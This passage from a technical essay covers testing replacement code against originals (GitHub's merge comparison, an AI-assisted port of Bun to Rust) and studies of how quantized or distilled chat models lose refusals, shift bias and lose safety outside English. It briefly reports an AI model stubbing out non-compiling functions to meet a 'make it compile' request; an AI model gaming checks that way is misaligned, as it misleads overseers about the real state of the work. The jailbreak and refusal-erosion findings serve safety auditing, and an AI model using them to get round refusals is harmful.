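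He used a tool called Scientist, which runs the old and the new code in random order on a sample of live requests, times both and compares the results. The user always gets the old code's result, even if the new code crashes, and Scientist records the crash. The engineer began with 1 per cent of requests to catch the obvious bugs, then raised the share to find rarer ones. For four days he collected mismatches overnight, fixed them in the morning and started again.

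Most of the early mismatches occurred because the old code timed out on merges that the new code completed. Many of the rest were harmless and came from the timestamp that each merge carries. The new code read the clock itself, so the two results differed whenever the clock moved on between runs. Passing the same time to both versions removed these mismatches.

In the remaining cases, the two programs really disagreed about a merge. In one group, one side had deleted a file and the other had changed its mode, which controls, for example, whether the file can run as a program. The new code correctly reported a conflict, while the old code deleted the file. In another case, the old code reported a successful merge although the merged file contained markers for 768 conflicts. Git's merge program returned the number of conflicts as its exit code, with zero meaning success, but a shell keeps only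 the last eight bits of an exit code. Since 768 is three times 256, it came out as zero, as the Therac-25's counter had at Yakima. The engineer fixed both faults in Git itself, where they had gone unnoticed for years.

A bug in the new code caused a third disagreement. The code picked the wrong merge base, so it found thousands of conflicts in a merge that was trivial for Git. The libgit2 developers had forgotten to implement the step of the calculation that discards redundant candidates. Tests written by the same developers would probably have missed that step too.

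The experiment eventually ran on every request for 24 hours without a mismatch. Over its whole run, it compared tens of millions of merges. If the true rate of differences is p, the chance that n independent comparisons show none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n. Ten million independent comparisons without a mismatch would therefore put the rate below about three in ten million, with 95 per cent confidence, for merges like the ones compared.

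GitHub's *Scientist* (2016) gives a further reason for using live data. Real databases contain corrupt and inconsistent records that no specification mentions, and users who run into them come to think of the resulting behaviour as correct. An engineer who doesn't know about these records will not write tests for them. The tool is unsafe for code with side effects, such as writing to a database that both versions share, because the new code's changes would affect real users, and GitHub uses it only for operations that read data. It also makes each request slower.

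The comparison could only show that the new code matched GitHub's old code, but users expected the website to do what Git did on their own computers. GitHub knew in 2015 that its old script did not behave exactly like the current version of Git. GitHub (2023) described a steady stream of support tickets from people who could merge files on their own computers but not on the website. It traced the problem to additional code for choosing the merge base. The company admitted that, from the users' point of view, its merges had not been correct. It replaced libgit2 with Git's new default method, merge-ort, and again ran both versions side by side. For rebases, which replay one set of changes on top of another, the engineers also ran the old and new code on every open proposal in GitHub's own main repository before trying the new code on customers' requests.

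### Bun

GitHub replaced one component in about five days of part-time work, whereas the translation of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days. Jarred Sumner used AI to translate it from the language Zig into Rust in May 2026. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused crashes and memory leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner wanted a mechanical translation that changed behaviour as little as possible, and he planned to tidy up the code later (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5.

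Before any code was translated, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust, and had it write up the result as a guide. Other instances of Claude documented when each piece of memory could safely be released. After a trial on three files, up to 64 instances at a time translated all 1,448 files. One instance wrote each file and two others reviewed it. During the main work, the reviewers saw only the changes, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing functions that did not compile with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

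Bun's own test suite was the main check that the Rust version behaved like the Zig version. The tests are written in TypeScript and check Bun from outside, so the same tests could run against both. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the new code when every test passed on all six platforms. He had not removed or skipped any tests, and he checked that they were really running. The project cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

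By July the team knew of 19 regressions that the tests had missed, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but works differently. For example, Zig always carries out an action placed inside an assertion, which is a check that something is true. The translation used a Rust assertion that is removed from the release version, along with any action inside it. One such action registered a file with the tool that refreshes a web page as a developer edits it. The refresh worked in the debugging version but sometimes failed in the release version.

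Another regression involved text files that use two bytes for each unit of text. If a file had an odd number of bytes, the Zig code ignored the last one, but the Rust code stopped the whole program. The test suite didn't cover such files, though someone's program evidently opened one. The team changed the Rust code to ignore the last byte too.

Users could also test the behaviours they relied on. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, had found that the Zig version leaked memory and failed to restore database connections after a pause. It tested the automatically translated Rust version for the same problems under its own workload, and the Rust version passed. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to the Rust version in June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed.

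The general release, version 1.4, followed on 20 August. The notes for the next version, 1.4.1, list 202 fixes, and Bun labels at least 15 of the problems as regressions in 1.4.0. Requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early. On macOS, some addresses on private networks stopped working. Converting a list that contained itself to text caused an error, which broke a popular 3D graphics library. The translation did not necessarily cause all of these regressions. The release post, *Bun 1.4* by Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026), also describes a new implementation of data streams, a change of memory allocator and much closer compatibility with Node.js, the program that Bun aims to replace. Because these changes shipped together with the port, a user whose program broke had no easy way to tell which one was responsible.

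Some of the breakage came from stricter behaviour. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026) describes four things that stopped working in two small projects after a Japanese developer upgraded Bun. For instance, Bun now rejected a loosely written settings file that it had previously accepted. As Hyrum's law predicts, somebody had come to depend on the old parser's leniency. The developer needed to make only small changes but had few automated tests, so did most of the checking by starting the programs and sending them requests.

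### Old behaviour that should not survive

Faithful copying also preserves faults. The Bun translation carried over an error from the Zig code, which could write one place past the end of a table. No real project reached that point under the old limit of 8.4 million file names, but the translators left in a temporary value that lowered the limit to 270,272, which real projects did reach. The copied fault then stopped the Rust program, which at least made the error visible. The Zig version for macOS and Linux had no check there and would have overwritten memory.

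The translation also kept much of the manual memory handling that Sumner had wanted to escape. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe". Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe sites. It concluded that safe code could replace most of those inherited from Zig, but that most of those connecting Bun to other languages would have to stay.

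Obsolete features are a similar problem, as Ariane 5's unnecessary alignment calculation showed. Feathers warns that users can force a project to keep behaviour its developers would rather drop. If GitHub's only goal had been to match the old script exactly, its engineers could have reached zero mismatches sooner by making the new code delete the wrong files and accept merges with 768 conflicts.

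Government system replacements give the objection some support. Canada had good reasons not to copy its old pay system exactly, because the government wanted to automate manual steps and stop entering the same data twice, according to the Auditor General of Canada. A complete copy would have kept the costs it was trying to cut. But the same audit shows the danger of dropping functions without finding out who needs them. Executives chose what to remove to fit a budget, and did not reconsider the expected savings afterwards. The auditors found that dropping functions such as retroactive pay had led to more errors and a longer backlog.

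The better reply to the objection separates finding a difference from deciding what to do about it. GitHub's engineer looked for every mismatch and then looked for its cause. He ignored the old code's timeouts, made the timestamps equal, repaired the new code's merge base and corrected the two faults in Git. By the time there were zero mismatches, he had explained or removed each difference, and the two programs agreed partly because the old one had improved.

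An improvement can also look like a failure. One of Bun's tests gave it a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error message instead of a crash. The old version produced the error because of a limit that nobody needed to preserve. The Rust version used less memory for each level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test.

Even when the old behaviour is clearly wrong, engineers have to decide how quickly to change it. When a program connected to a website, Bun could check the site's certificate against a name that came from user input instead of the address in the link. This was insecure, so version 1.4.1 ended it at once, though programs that need a different name can still set one explicitly. Bun also let programs overwrite certain values that the JavaScript standard protects when it combined several files into one. This was merely incorrect, so the team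 kept it for the time being, added an option to turn it off and announced that a later release would do so by default, which gives people who depend on it time to adapt. A team can plan changes this way only if it finds the differences before users complain about them.

### When the system is a language model

Someone who copies a language model has one advantage over the Phoenix team, which is that the original still runs and can serve as the reference. A company can send both models the same live requests and show users only the original's replies. This is safe for plain conversation, but an agent that sends emails or edits files has to run in a sandbox, for the same reason that Scientist can't be used on code with side effects.

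The comparison itself is harder, because a chat model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Two runs of the same model can give different replies. GitHub removed a similar nuisance by giving both programs the same time, and people who test models can fix some conditions too, such as the date in the chat template. The random choice of words remains. Suppose that the original refuses some borderline request with probability p and the copy with probability q. If each answers once, they disagree with probability

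d = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If the original and the copy both refuse 90 per cent of the time, they disagree in 18 per cent of comparisons, although nothing has changed. If the copy's rate drops to 80 per cent, disagreement rises only to 26 per cent. If the original refuses half the time, the two disagree half the time whatever the copy's rate, so comparing single answers can't reveal a change. The tester has to ask repeatedly and compare refusal rates. Even with 100 answers from each model, a drop from 90 to 80 per cent is only about twice the standard error. Later regression tests for models handle this noise more carefully.

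Tests also cover less of a chat model's behaviour than of a conventional program's. Bun's 60,000 tests missed at least 19 regressions, even though the program's correct output is mostly well defined. People can ask a chat model anything, in any words, and no finite set of tests covers that. By the rule used for the merges, if 500 prompts showed no change, up to 0.6 per cent of similar prompts could still have changed, and the result would give no assurance about different ones. Live requests help because they include things that no tester would think of, but they come mostly from ordinary use. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a particular kind of dangerous request, a million compared conversations will contain about ten of them. If the original refused all ten and the copy refused none, the two would differ in 0.001 per cent of conversations.

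Repairs are also less predictable in a model than in code. GitHub's engineer fixed the affected merges by adding the missing step. A developer who finds that a copied model no longer refuses some request can train it on that request, but the training adjusts weights that also produce other replies. The developer therefore has to repeat the whole comparison after each repair.

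## Four-bit copies of chat models

In November 2026 Kaya gave the same prompts to three small chat models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) and to their 4-bit copies. Kaya pre-registered the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data, but in a private repository rather than a public registry. The experiments took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory.

In one kind of test, the free start, the models wrote their own replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts that word a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. In the other, the forced start, the models received plainly harmful requests and had to continue a reply whose first eight tokens already complied. Another language model then judged whether each reply did what the request asked.

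### The null build

Kaya had the models always choose the most probable token instead of picking at random. Kaya also reran two of the models on 100 prompts with the same weights, and they produced identical text every time. Any difference between an original and its copy therefore had to come from the rounding.

But a difference in text may mean very little. To check this, Kaya made a null build of each model, an 8-bit copy. Eight bits allow 256 levels instead of 16, so the gaps between levels are 17 times smaller, and the copies predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals. Yet in the forced start, only 8, 35 and 7 per cent of the copies' replies matched the originals' token for token, and the judge's verdict changed on 9.6, 10.1 and 3.0 per cent of prompts.

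The overall rates of harmful replies changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, all within sampling error. For Llama, about 57 of 562 verdicts changed, roughly 32 in one direction and 25 in the other. Kaya's explanation is that many replies in the forced start are close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so a tiny change in the weights alters an early token and the rest of the reply follows from it.

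An auditor without a null build could look at those 57 prompts and report that quantization had changed a tenth of the model's safety behaviour. That would be misleading, as Llama's 4-bit copy shows. In the forced start, its verdict differed from the original's on 104 prompts, but half changed in each direction, so the rate did not change.

### A worked paired test

In the free start, the 4-bit Llama did change. Kaya gave the original and the copy the same 400 jailbreak prompts. The original complied with 45.0 per cent of them and the copy with 34.8 per cent. In numbers of prompts:

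| | Copy complied | Copy did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
| Original did not comply | 13 | 207 |

The 333 prompts on which the two agree carry no information about the direction of a change. If rounding had no net effect, each of the other 67 would be equally likely to fall in either of the two remaining cells, like 67 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 is

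p = 2 · Σ C(67, i) / 2⁶⁷, summed over i from 0 to 13,

which is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. Using the same prompts for both models also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the 10.3-point drop is about 2.0 points, whereas two separate samples of 400 prompts would have given about 3.4. The 8-bit copy's rate on these prompts fell by only 1.3 points, which is within the noise.

Kaya had first noticed the effect on a separate set of 200 prompts, where the drop was 14.5 points. Qwen3-4B had also seemed to change on those prompts, complying 10.0 points more often (p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁴). On the 400 new prompts, its shift was only 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Testing several copies on one set of prompts and reporting the largest change tends to exaggerate that change.

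The Llama copy did not become better at recognising harm. It refused 15.2 per cent of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5 per cent, though it refused ordinary safe requests about as often as before. The shift also disappeared when Kaya made replies to the same jailbreaks begin with a stock phrase of agreement, so it seems to depend on the model generating its own opening words.

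Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction, and only in the forced start. Its 4-bit copy produced harmful content in 24.2 per cent of cases, against 18.0 per cent for the original. The verdict changed to harmful in 68 cases and from harmful in 33. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies from the three models by hand, without knowing which version had written which. For Qwen2.5-3B, these labels showed a much larger increase of 19.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval 6.0 to 33.4). Most replies had been cut off at 128 tokens, and the judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if harmful content had already appeared, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to supply it. The direction of the shift is therefore better established than its size.

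### Real and artificial rounding errors

Four-bit rounding might have these effects because of the particular errors it makes, or because any disturbance of that size would have them. To separate the two explanations, Kaya built models with artificial errors. The 4-bit copy has weights W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding error. The mirrored build has weights W − E, which reverses the sign of every error. For three other builds, Kaya shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, and for another three, Kaya replaced them with random noise of the same overall size. Of the last two builds, one had half the real error and the other had twice the real error.

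| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The figures are changes in the percentage of replies that complied. Most of the pattern fits a simple approximation, in which a small change E in the weights changes the compliance rate by about g · E, where g is the rate's sensitivity to each weight. Doubling E then doubles the effect, and reversing E reverses it. A random error is as likely to raise the rate as lower it, so its average effect is zero. The fit is rough, since the mirrored Llama moved by much less than 10.3 points, and neither mirrored result is significant by itself. But each differs clearly from the result for the real copy,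 which would not happen if all damage to a model's weights had the same effect.

Random errors can do harm even if their average is zero. The six artificial errors moved Llama by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. The three shuffled ones produced about half the real shift on average. Part of Llama's change may therefore come from the mix of error sizes in each group rather than from which weight received which error, but six builds are too few to tell.

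People who quantize models often check perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. With the half-size error, Llama was already 5.8 points less compliant, but its perplexity had risen by only about half a per cent, which such a check would probably miss.

Other 4-bit formats make different errors and had different effects. MXFP4, which damaged text prediction more than any other format, left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start rate unchanged but made Llama 16.0 points less compliant with jailbreaks. Q4_K_M shifted neither model, although it takes the same space (5.00 bits per weight) as another format that did shift Qwen2.5-3B. Kaya found nothing that predicted which copies would change, so the advice is to use 8 bits where memory allows and otherwise to test each copy against its original.

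### Copies that kept their quality and lost refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026) directly examined the retention assumption by checking whether a good quality score makes it unnecessary to test refusal. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format, built from six models with one to seven billion weights and three families of format, GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ. GGUF, the file format of the program llama.cpp, comes in many sizes and keeps some parts of the model more precise than others. AWQ and GPTQ both produce 4-bit copies and use sample text to decide how to round. AWQ rescales the weights that matter most for that text before rounding them, while GPTQ rounds a few weights at a time and adjusts the rest to make up for the errors.

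In nine combinations, quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. In a tenth, quality fell by 2.1 points and refusals by 11.4. The worst case was a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B. Its BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer, rose by 8.5 points, while its refusal rate fell by 68.2 points. Someone who tested safety only when quality looked doubtful would have approved this copy.

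Seven of the ten were among the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies. The other three were among the 34 GGUF copies, at the two smallest sizes. No Q4_K_M copy's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points, as measured by the model that judged the replies, which agrees with Kaya's result for that format.

Kadadekar also found that copies that refused less often had usually lost the standard opening phrase for refusals, and that their remaining refusals were longer and started in more varied ways. This fits the earlier finding that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens. A score built from four such features flagged all ten problem copies and left 23 of the 45 quantized copies in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar set the score's weights and thresholds using those same copies, and warns against using it elsewhere without recalibration.

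### Why audits disagree

Both studies tested Llama-3.2-3B, but their results differ. With AWQ, Kadadekar's copy had a refusal rate on harmful requests 22.7 points lower than the original's, while Kaya's copy complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original. With GPTQ, the refusal rate of Kadadekar's copy was 20.9 points lower than the original's, and the jailbreak compliance rate of Kaya's copy was 5.2 points lower.

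Both the prompts and the copies were different. AWQ is a procedure whose result depends on the software and the sample text. If each rounding error changes behaviour in its own way, two AWQ copies of one model can differ as much as copies in two different formats.

Software may also explain some of the gap between formats. Kadadekar ran the GGUF copies in llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ copies in separate libraries. If a library wrapped the prompts in a slightly different chat template, refusals could fall even if rounding had no effect. The 8-point rises in quality suggest that something besides rounding may have changed. Kaya checked for a software effect by running the unrounded models in both of the programs used, and found no significant difference.

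Sample size also matters. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested Qwen3-4B on 300 unsafe requests. AWQ lowered the rate of compliance from 14.7 to 11.0 per cent, while a simpler 4-bit method raised it to 19.0. If one compares only the rates, the standard error of each difference is about three points, so without a paired test either change could be noise. A separate test of willingness to deceive gave a clearer result. The copy made with the simpler method went along with 53.7 per cent of requests, compared with 42.7 for the original.

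The other large source of disagreement is how an audit scores a reply. One common method searches for phrases such as "I cannot", and another has a language model judge the reply. On one copy in Kadadekar's audit, the two methods gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart. Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9 per cent of them, and all ten problem copies were still classed as problems under its labels. No human checked either judge's labels.

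Judges are especially unreliable on copies that no longer write properly. When Agnihotri and colleagues rounded the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to four bits, the judge scored it as fulfilling 77.6 per cent of unsafe requests, up from 56.7. But a separate check marked 42 per cent of the replies to the same requests as incoherent because they were so repetitive, so at least 19 per cent of all the replies must have been counted as both "fulfilled" and incoherent. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a copy of Gemma-7B made with SmoothQuant produced only irrelevant or invalid text. Two automatic classifiers scored it as complying with every harmful request. The researchers noticed this and left the copy out of their later analysis.

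### An unchanged refusal direction

Comparing a copy's refusal direction with the original's is easy, but it is not a reliable substitute for scoring the copy's replies. Kadadekar measured the cosine between the two directions for the AWQ and GPTQ copies. It was above 0.97 for every copy, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

This is less surprising because the direction is a difference between two averages. Suppose that rounding adds the same vector d to every activation. The new direction is then

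(harmful average + d) − (harmless average + d) = harmful average − harmless average,

which is exactly the old one. What matters for behaviour is how far each prompt's activation extends along that direction. Imagine a model that refuses whenever this distance exceeds 5, with harmful prompts at 5.5 and harmless ones at 1. If d moves everything back by 1, harmful prompts end up at 4.5 and harmless ones at 0. The direction is the same and so is the gap between the groups, but the model no longer refuses anything.

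Kaya measured these distances and found that the real rounding error moved Qwen2.5-3B away from refusal and Llama slightly towards it, consistent with their behaviour. The mirrored errors did the reverse. But distance predicted behaviour poorly. MXFP4 and one of the random errors moved Qwen2.5-3B nearly as far without making it more compliant, and the real 4-bit copy moved even further in the free start, where its behaviour did not shift. Rounding also alters the later layers, which turn the activations into words, so the point at which the model starts to refuse may move too.

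Similar internals did not guarantee similar behaviour in models that read images either. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4-bit rounding with pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero. Pruning preserved more of the original's network of important components than rounding did, though it rotated many of the features those components compute. Pruning was also the method that sharply reduced genuine refusals.

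### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

A copy can keep refusing harmful requests and still change in how it writes about groups of people. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) tested this on larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, at precisions from 16 bits down to about two. In one test, the model was told to continue an article whose opening expressed a stereotype. The original Qwen challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 85.6 per cent of its answers, and the original Gemma in 63.4 per cent.

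In every copy that Ferrara tested with 4.0 or more bits per weight, these rates stayed within five points of the original's. At 2.8 bits and below, they fell by 25 to 54 points. Qwen's smallest copies often just repeated the opening they had been given, while Gemma's 2.2-bit copy kept writing but endorsed the stereotype in 45.1 per cent of answers, up from 28.2, although a second judge found a rise of only 5 points. Bonsai-27B, which another company had retrained from Qwen to work with one bit per weight, endorsed it in 28.1 per cent, up from 7.7, and both judges found a large rise. One opening attacked parents who belong to a Korean religion. The original Qwen answered with the religion's history of humanism and social justice, but Bonsai added that the children show signs of social anxiety.

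Bonsai still refused 98.8 per cent of directly harmful requests, so it would have passed a refusal test. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice bias test fell by 7.7 points, a small warning sign compared with the change in its open-ended answers.

The revised results are milder than the first ones. In August 2026 Ferrara wrote in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that quantized models volunteered stereotypes in roughly one in four open-ended answers while passing the usual safety checks. That figure was about the same at every level of compression, so it mainly reflected how often the models produce stereotypes regardless of compression. The revised study compares each copy with its own original and, for 4-bit copies with reasoning switched off, finds no increase of three points or more. It also doesn't count a repeated opening as the model's own opinion. Before Ferrara added this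 rule, one judge had labelled 134 such repetitions as endorsements.

Ferrara also measured how many bits per weight each file used. Two copies labelled "3-bit" used 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight, because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. An audit that groups copies by label can therefore put a copy that keeps its behaviour in the same group as one that loses it.

Other studies of bias report small or mixed average effects. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues) found that quantization can reduce toxic language. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) examined 50 quantized models and argues that averages hide the harm. Up to 21 per cent of answers switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. Uncertain answers switched 3 to 11 times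 more often than confident ones.

Kaya's null build suggests that some of these switches would follow almost any small change to the weights, since an 8-bit copy can change up to a tenth of verdicts with no net effect. The switches still matter to a person who now receives a biased answer, but about as many people now receive an unbiased one. It would be more worrying if the switches went in one direction for a particular group and cancelled out only in the total. An auditor can check for this by scoring each group separately.

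### Losses outside English

Most safety tests are in English, and 4-bit copies can pass them while losing safe behaviour in other languages. Al Hakim and colleagues gave three models the same harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. The table shows the percentage of safe replies.

| Model | Language | Original | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 78.7 |
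| | Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| | Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 87.1 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| | Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 74.5 |
| | Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 72.3 |
| Gemma-7B | English | 92.9 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| | Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 43.9 |
| | Arabic | 57.1 | 56.0 | 55.8 |

In English, the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen and Gemma look as good as the originals. In Korean, the share of safe replies was about seven points lower in the GPTQ copies of both models. Llama lost more than half of its safe replies in Korean and Arabic under GPTQ, though the original was already poor at both. The scoring had a separate category for nonsense, so some of the lost safe replies may have become nonsense rather than harmful.

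A likely reason is that refusal in these languages was already weaker in the original models. Safety training uses mostly English examples, so a model may only narrowly refuse a harmful request in Korean, and a small error from quantization is then enough to make it comply. Qwen fits this explanation less well, because the original model was nearly as safe in Korean and Arabic as in English, and GPTQ still reduced its safe replies in those languages. The sample text used to guide AWQ and GPTQ might also contribute if it contains little Korean or Arabic.

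### Quantization compared with pruning and distillation

Quantization does the least damage to ability of the common ways to shrink a model, but it is less clear whether it also does the least damage to safety. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared quantization with pruning and distillation on more than 40 datasets. It scored each copy relative to its original, with 100 meaning no loss. The safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal to assist with misuse and avoidance of over-refusal.

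| Original | Copy | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8 | 87.4 | 98.0 |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| | Wanda, half the weights pruned | 83.7 | 40.2 | 100.7 |
| | Minitron-Width, distilled | 95.1 | 61.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AWQ, 4-bit | 99.0 | 95.4 | 93.1 |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.1 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| | Wanda, half the weights pruned | 90.4 | 79.2 | 76.7 |
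| | Low-Rank Clone, distilled | 91.9 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

The GPTQ copy of Llama kept almost all its knowledge but lost about a sixth of its safety score. The pruned copy lost most of its reasoning ability but none of its safety score. The same pruning method lowered Qwen's safety score by almost a quarter, so even the ranking of methods depends on the model. The distilled copies did badly on safety in both families, but the losses can't all be attributed to distillation, because these students were about half the size of their teachers and their makers had cut down the network before training it.

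Across 17 copies, retained ability correlated strongly with truthfulness, robustness and ethics, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.90. The correlation was −0.04 for safety, and the correlations for fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not significant. With so few copies, the safety result is compatible with a true correlation from roughly −0.5 to 0.45, so a moderate relationship could still exist, but it would be too weak to rely on when approving a single copy.

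The split makes some sense because a model needs knowledge to be truthful, while refusing requires much less ability. A copy that forgets facts does worse on both knowledge and truthfulness. A copy that has become bad at everything may also be bad at carrying out harmful requests, which can raise its safety score.

### Repairing a quantized model

When a copy has lost refusals, the simplest repair is to round less. One way to do so without giving up all the savings is to find the weights that matter most for the endangered behaviour and leave those alone. Al Hakim and colleagues gave every weight a score,

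score = sensitivity on safety or fairness examples − β × sensitivity on general text,

where sensitivity is the average squared gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects the model's error on those examples, and β is a constant, usually 1. They added the scores for safety and fairness, kept the top 60 per cent of weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to four with AWQ. No retraining was necessary.

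The repaired Qwen gave safe replies to 90.1 per cent of the Korean requests, against 80.2 for ordinary AWQ and 81.3 for the original. The repaired Llama did so for 66.1 per cent, against 9.6 for ordinary AWQ and 15.2 for the original. Most operators would welcome safer replies, but the repair did not preserve the original models' behaviour. The procedure leaves most weights unchanged and rounds the others, which doesn't explain why a copy would be so much safer than the original. One possibility, suggested by Kaya's experiments, is that rounding a different subset of weights creates a new error that happens to push the model towards refusal. A copy that has changed this much needs a test for over-refusal in the same languages.

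The repair also uses a lot of memory. Keeping 60 per cent of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at four averages 11.2 bits per weight, more than an ordinary 8-bit copy. Keeping only 20 per cent at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4. That version of Llama still gave harmful replies less often than the original on one English test (4.8 per cent against 6.1), but its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell by 2.7 points.

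While it writes, a chat model stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. With long texts this store, the KV cache, can take up more memory than anything else, so operators often round it and leave the weights at full precision. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) measured the effect in eleven models. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously refused, while its perplexity rose by only 3 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3 per cent of its refusals at four bits, while Gemma-2-9B lost hardly any until the cache was reduced to two bits. In a common serving program, Qwen lost 30.3 per cent of its refusals even with an 8-bit floating-point cache, because that number format uses most of its bits for range and few for precision. Eight-bit rounding therefore can't be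 assumed to leave a model's behaviour unchanged.

The cause, according to Xu and colleagues, is often a few outlier channels. A channel is one coordinate of the stored vectors, and some channels take much larger values than others. If all of them share one scale, the largest determines the spacing between levels. Suppose that one channel covers a range of 30 and the channels that carry refusal cover a range of 1. With 15 steps across the full range, each step is 2, and everything the refusal channels hold rounds to one or two levels. If each channel has its own scale, their step shrinks to about 0.07. The average squared error grows with the square of the step, so separate scales remove a share of it equal to

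1 − (channel's range / largest range)²,

or 99.9 per cent in this example. The share is zero for the outlier itself, which gains nothing from a separate scale.

Xu and colleagues use a quick test to choose a repair. They first find the layer where rounding does the most damage to refusals. They then round that layer once with a shared scale and once with separate scales, and use as few as 20 harmful prompts to measure how many refusals the separate scales save. If separate scales save most of the refusals, giving each block of 64 channels its own scale usually works. If they save few, refusal depends on the outlier channels, and the most affected layers should be kept at 16 bits. Some models spread refusal over many layers and need both measures.

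The procedure takes about 35 minutes on one graphics processor and needs no retraining. In the best case it recovered 97 per cent of the lost refusals while slowing the model by less than 1 per cent. That figure covers only regained refusals, so an operator would still have to check that the repaired model has not started refusing harmless requests.

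## Students distilled from reasoning models

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, along with six smaller models distilled from it. These students have 1.5 to 70 billion weights, so they run on much cheaper hardware. DeepSeek made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples of R1's output, including its chains of thought. Each student therefore has two originals, where a quantized model has one: R1, which it imitates, and the model that supplied its starting weights. It can fail to pick up a disposition from R1 and can also lose one that the starting model had.

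According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, DeepSeek trained R1 for safety using reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, but documented no such training for the students. The students' safety therefore had to come from the text R1 generated or survive from the starting model. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) examined which properties developers had reported for their reasoning models. For the R1 students, it found a safety evaluation but nothing on toxicity, stereotyping, privacy or moral judgement, so outside researchers had to investigate those.

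### Six students tested in Chinese

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecoms company China Unicom made an early comparison of all six students with the models they came from. The benchmark they used has multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model recognises risky content, and open questions, which test whether it declines to answer. In the table, the first figure is the percentage for the chat version of the starting model and the second is the percentage for the student.

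| Starting model | Risks recognised | Discrimination recognised | Risky questions declined | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 50.7 → 38.3 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 61.5 → 36.1 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
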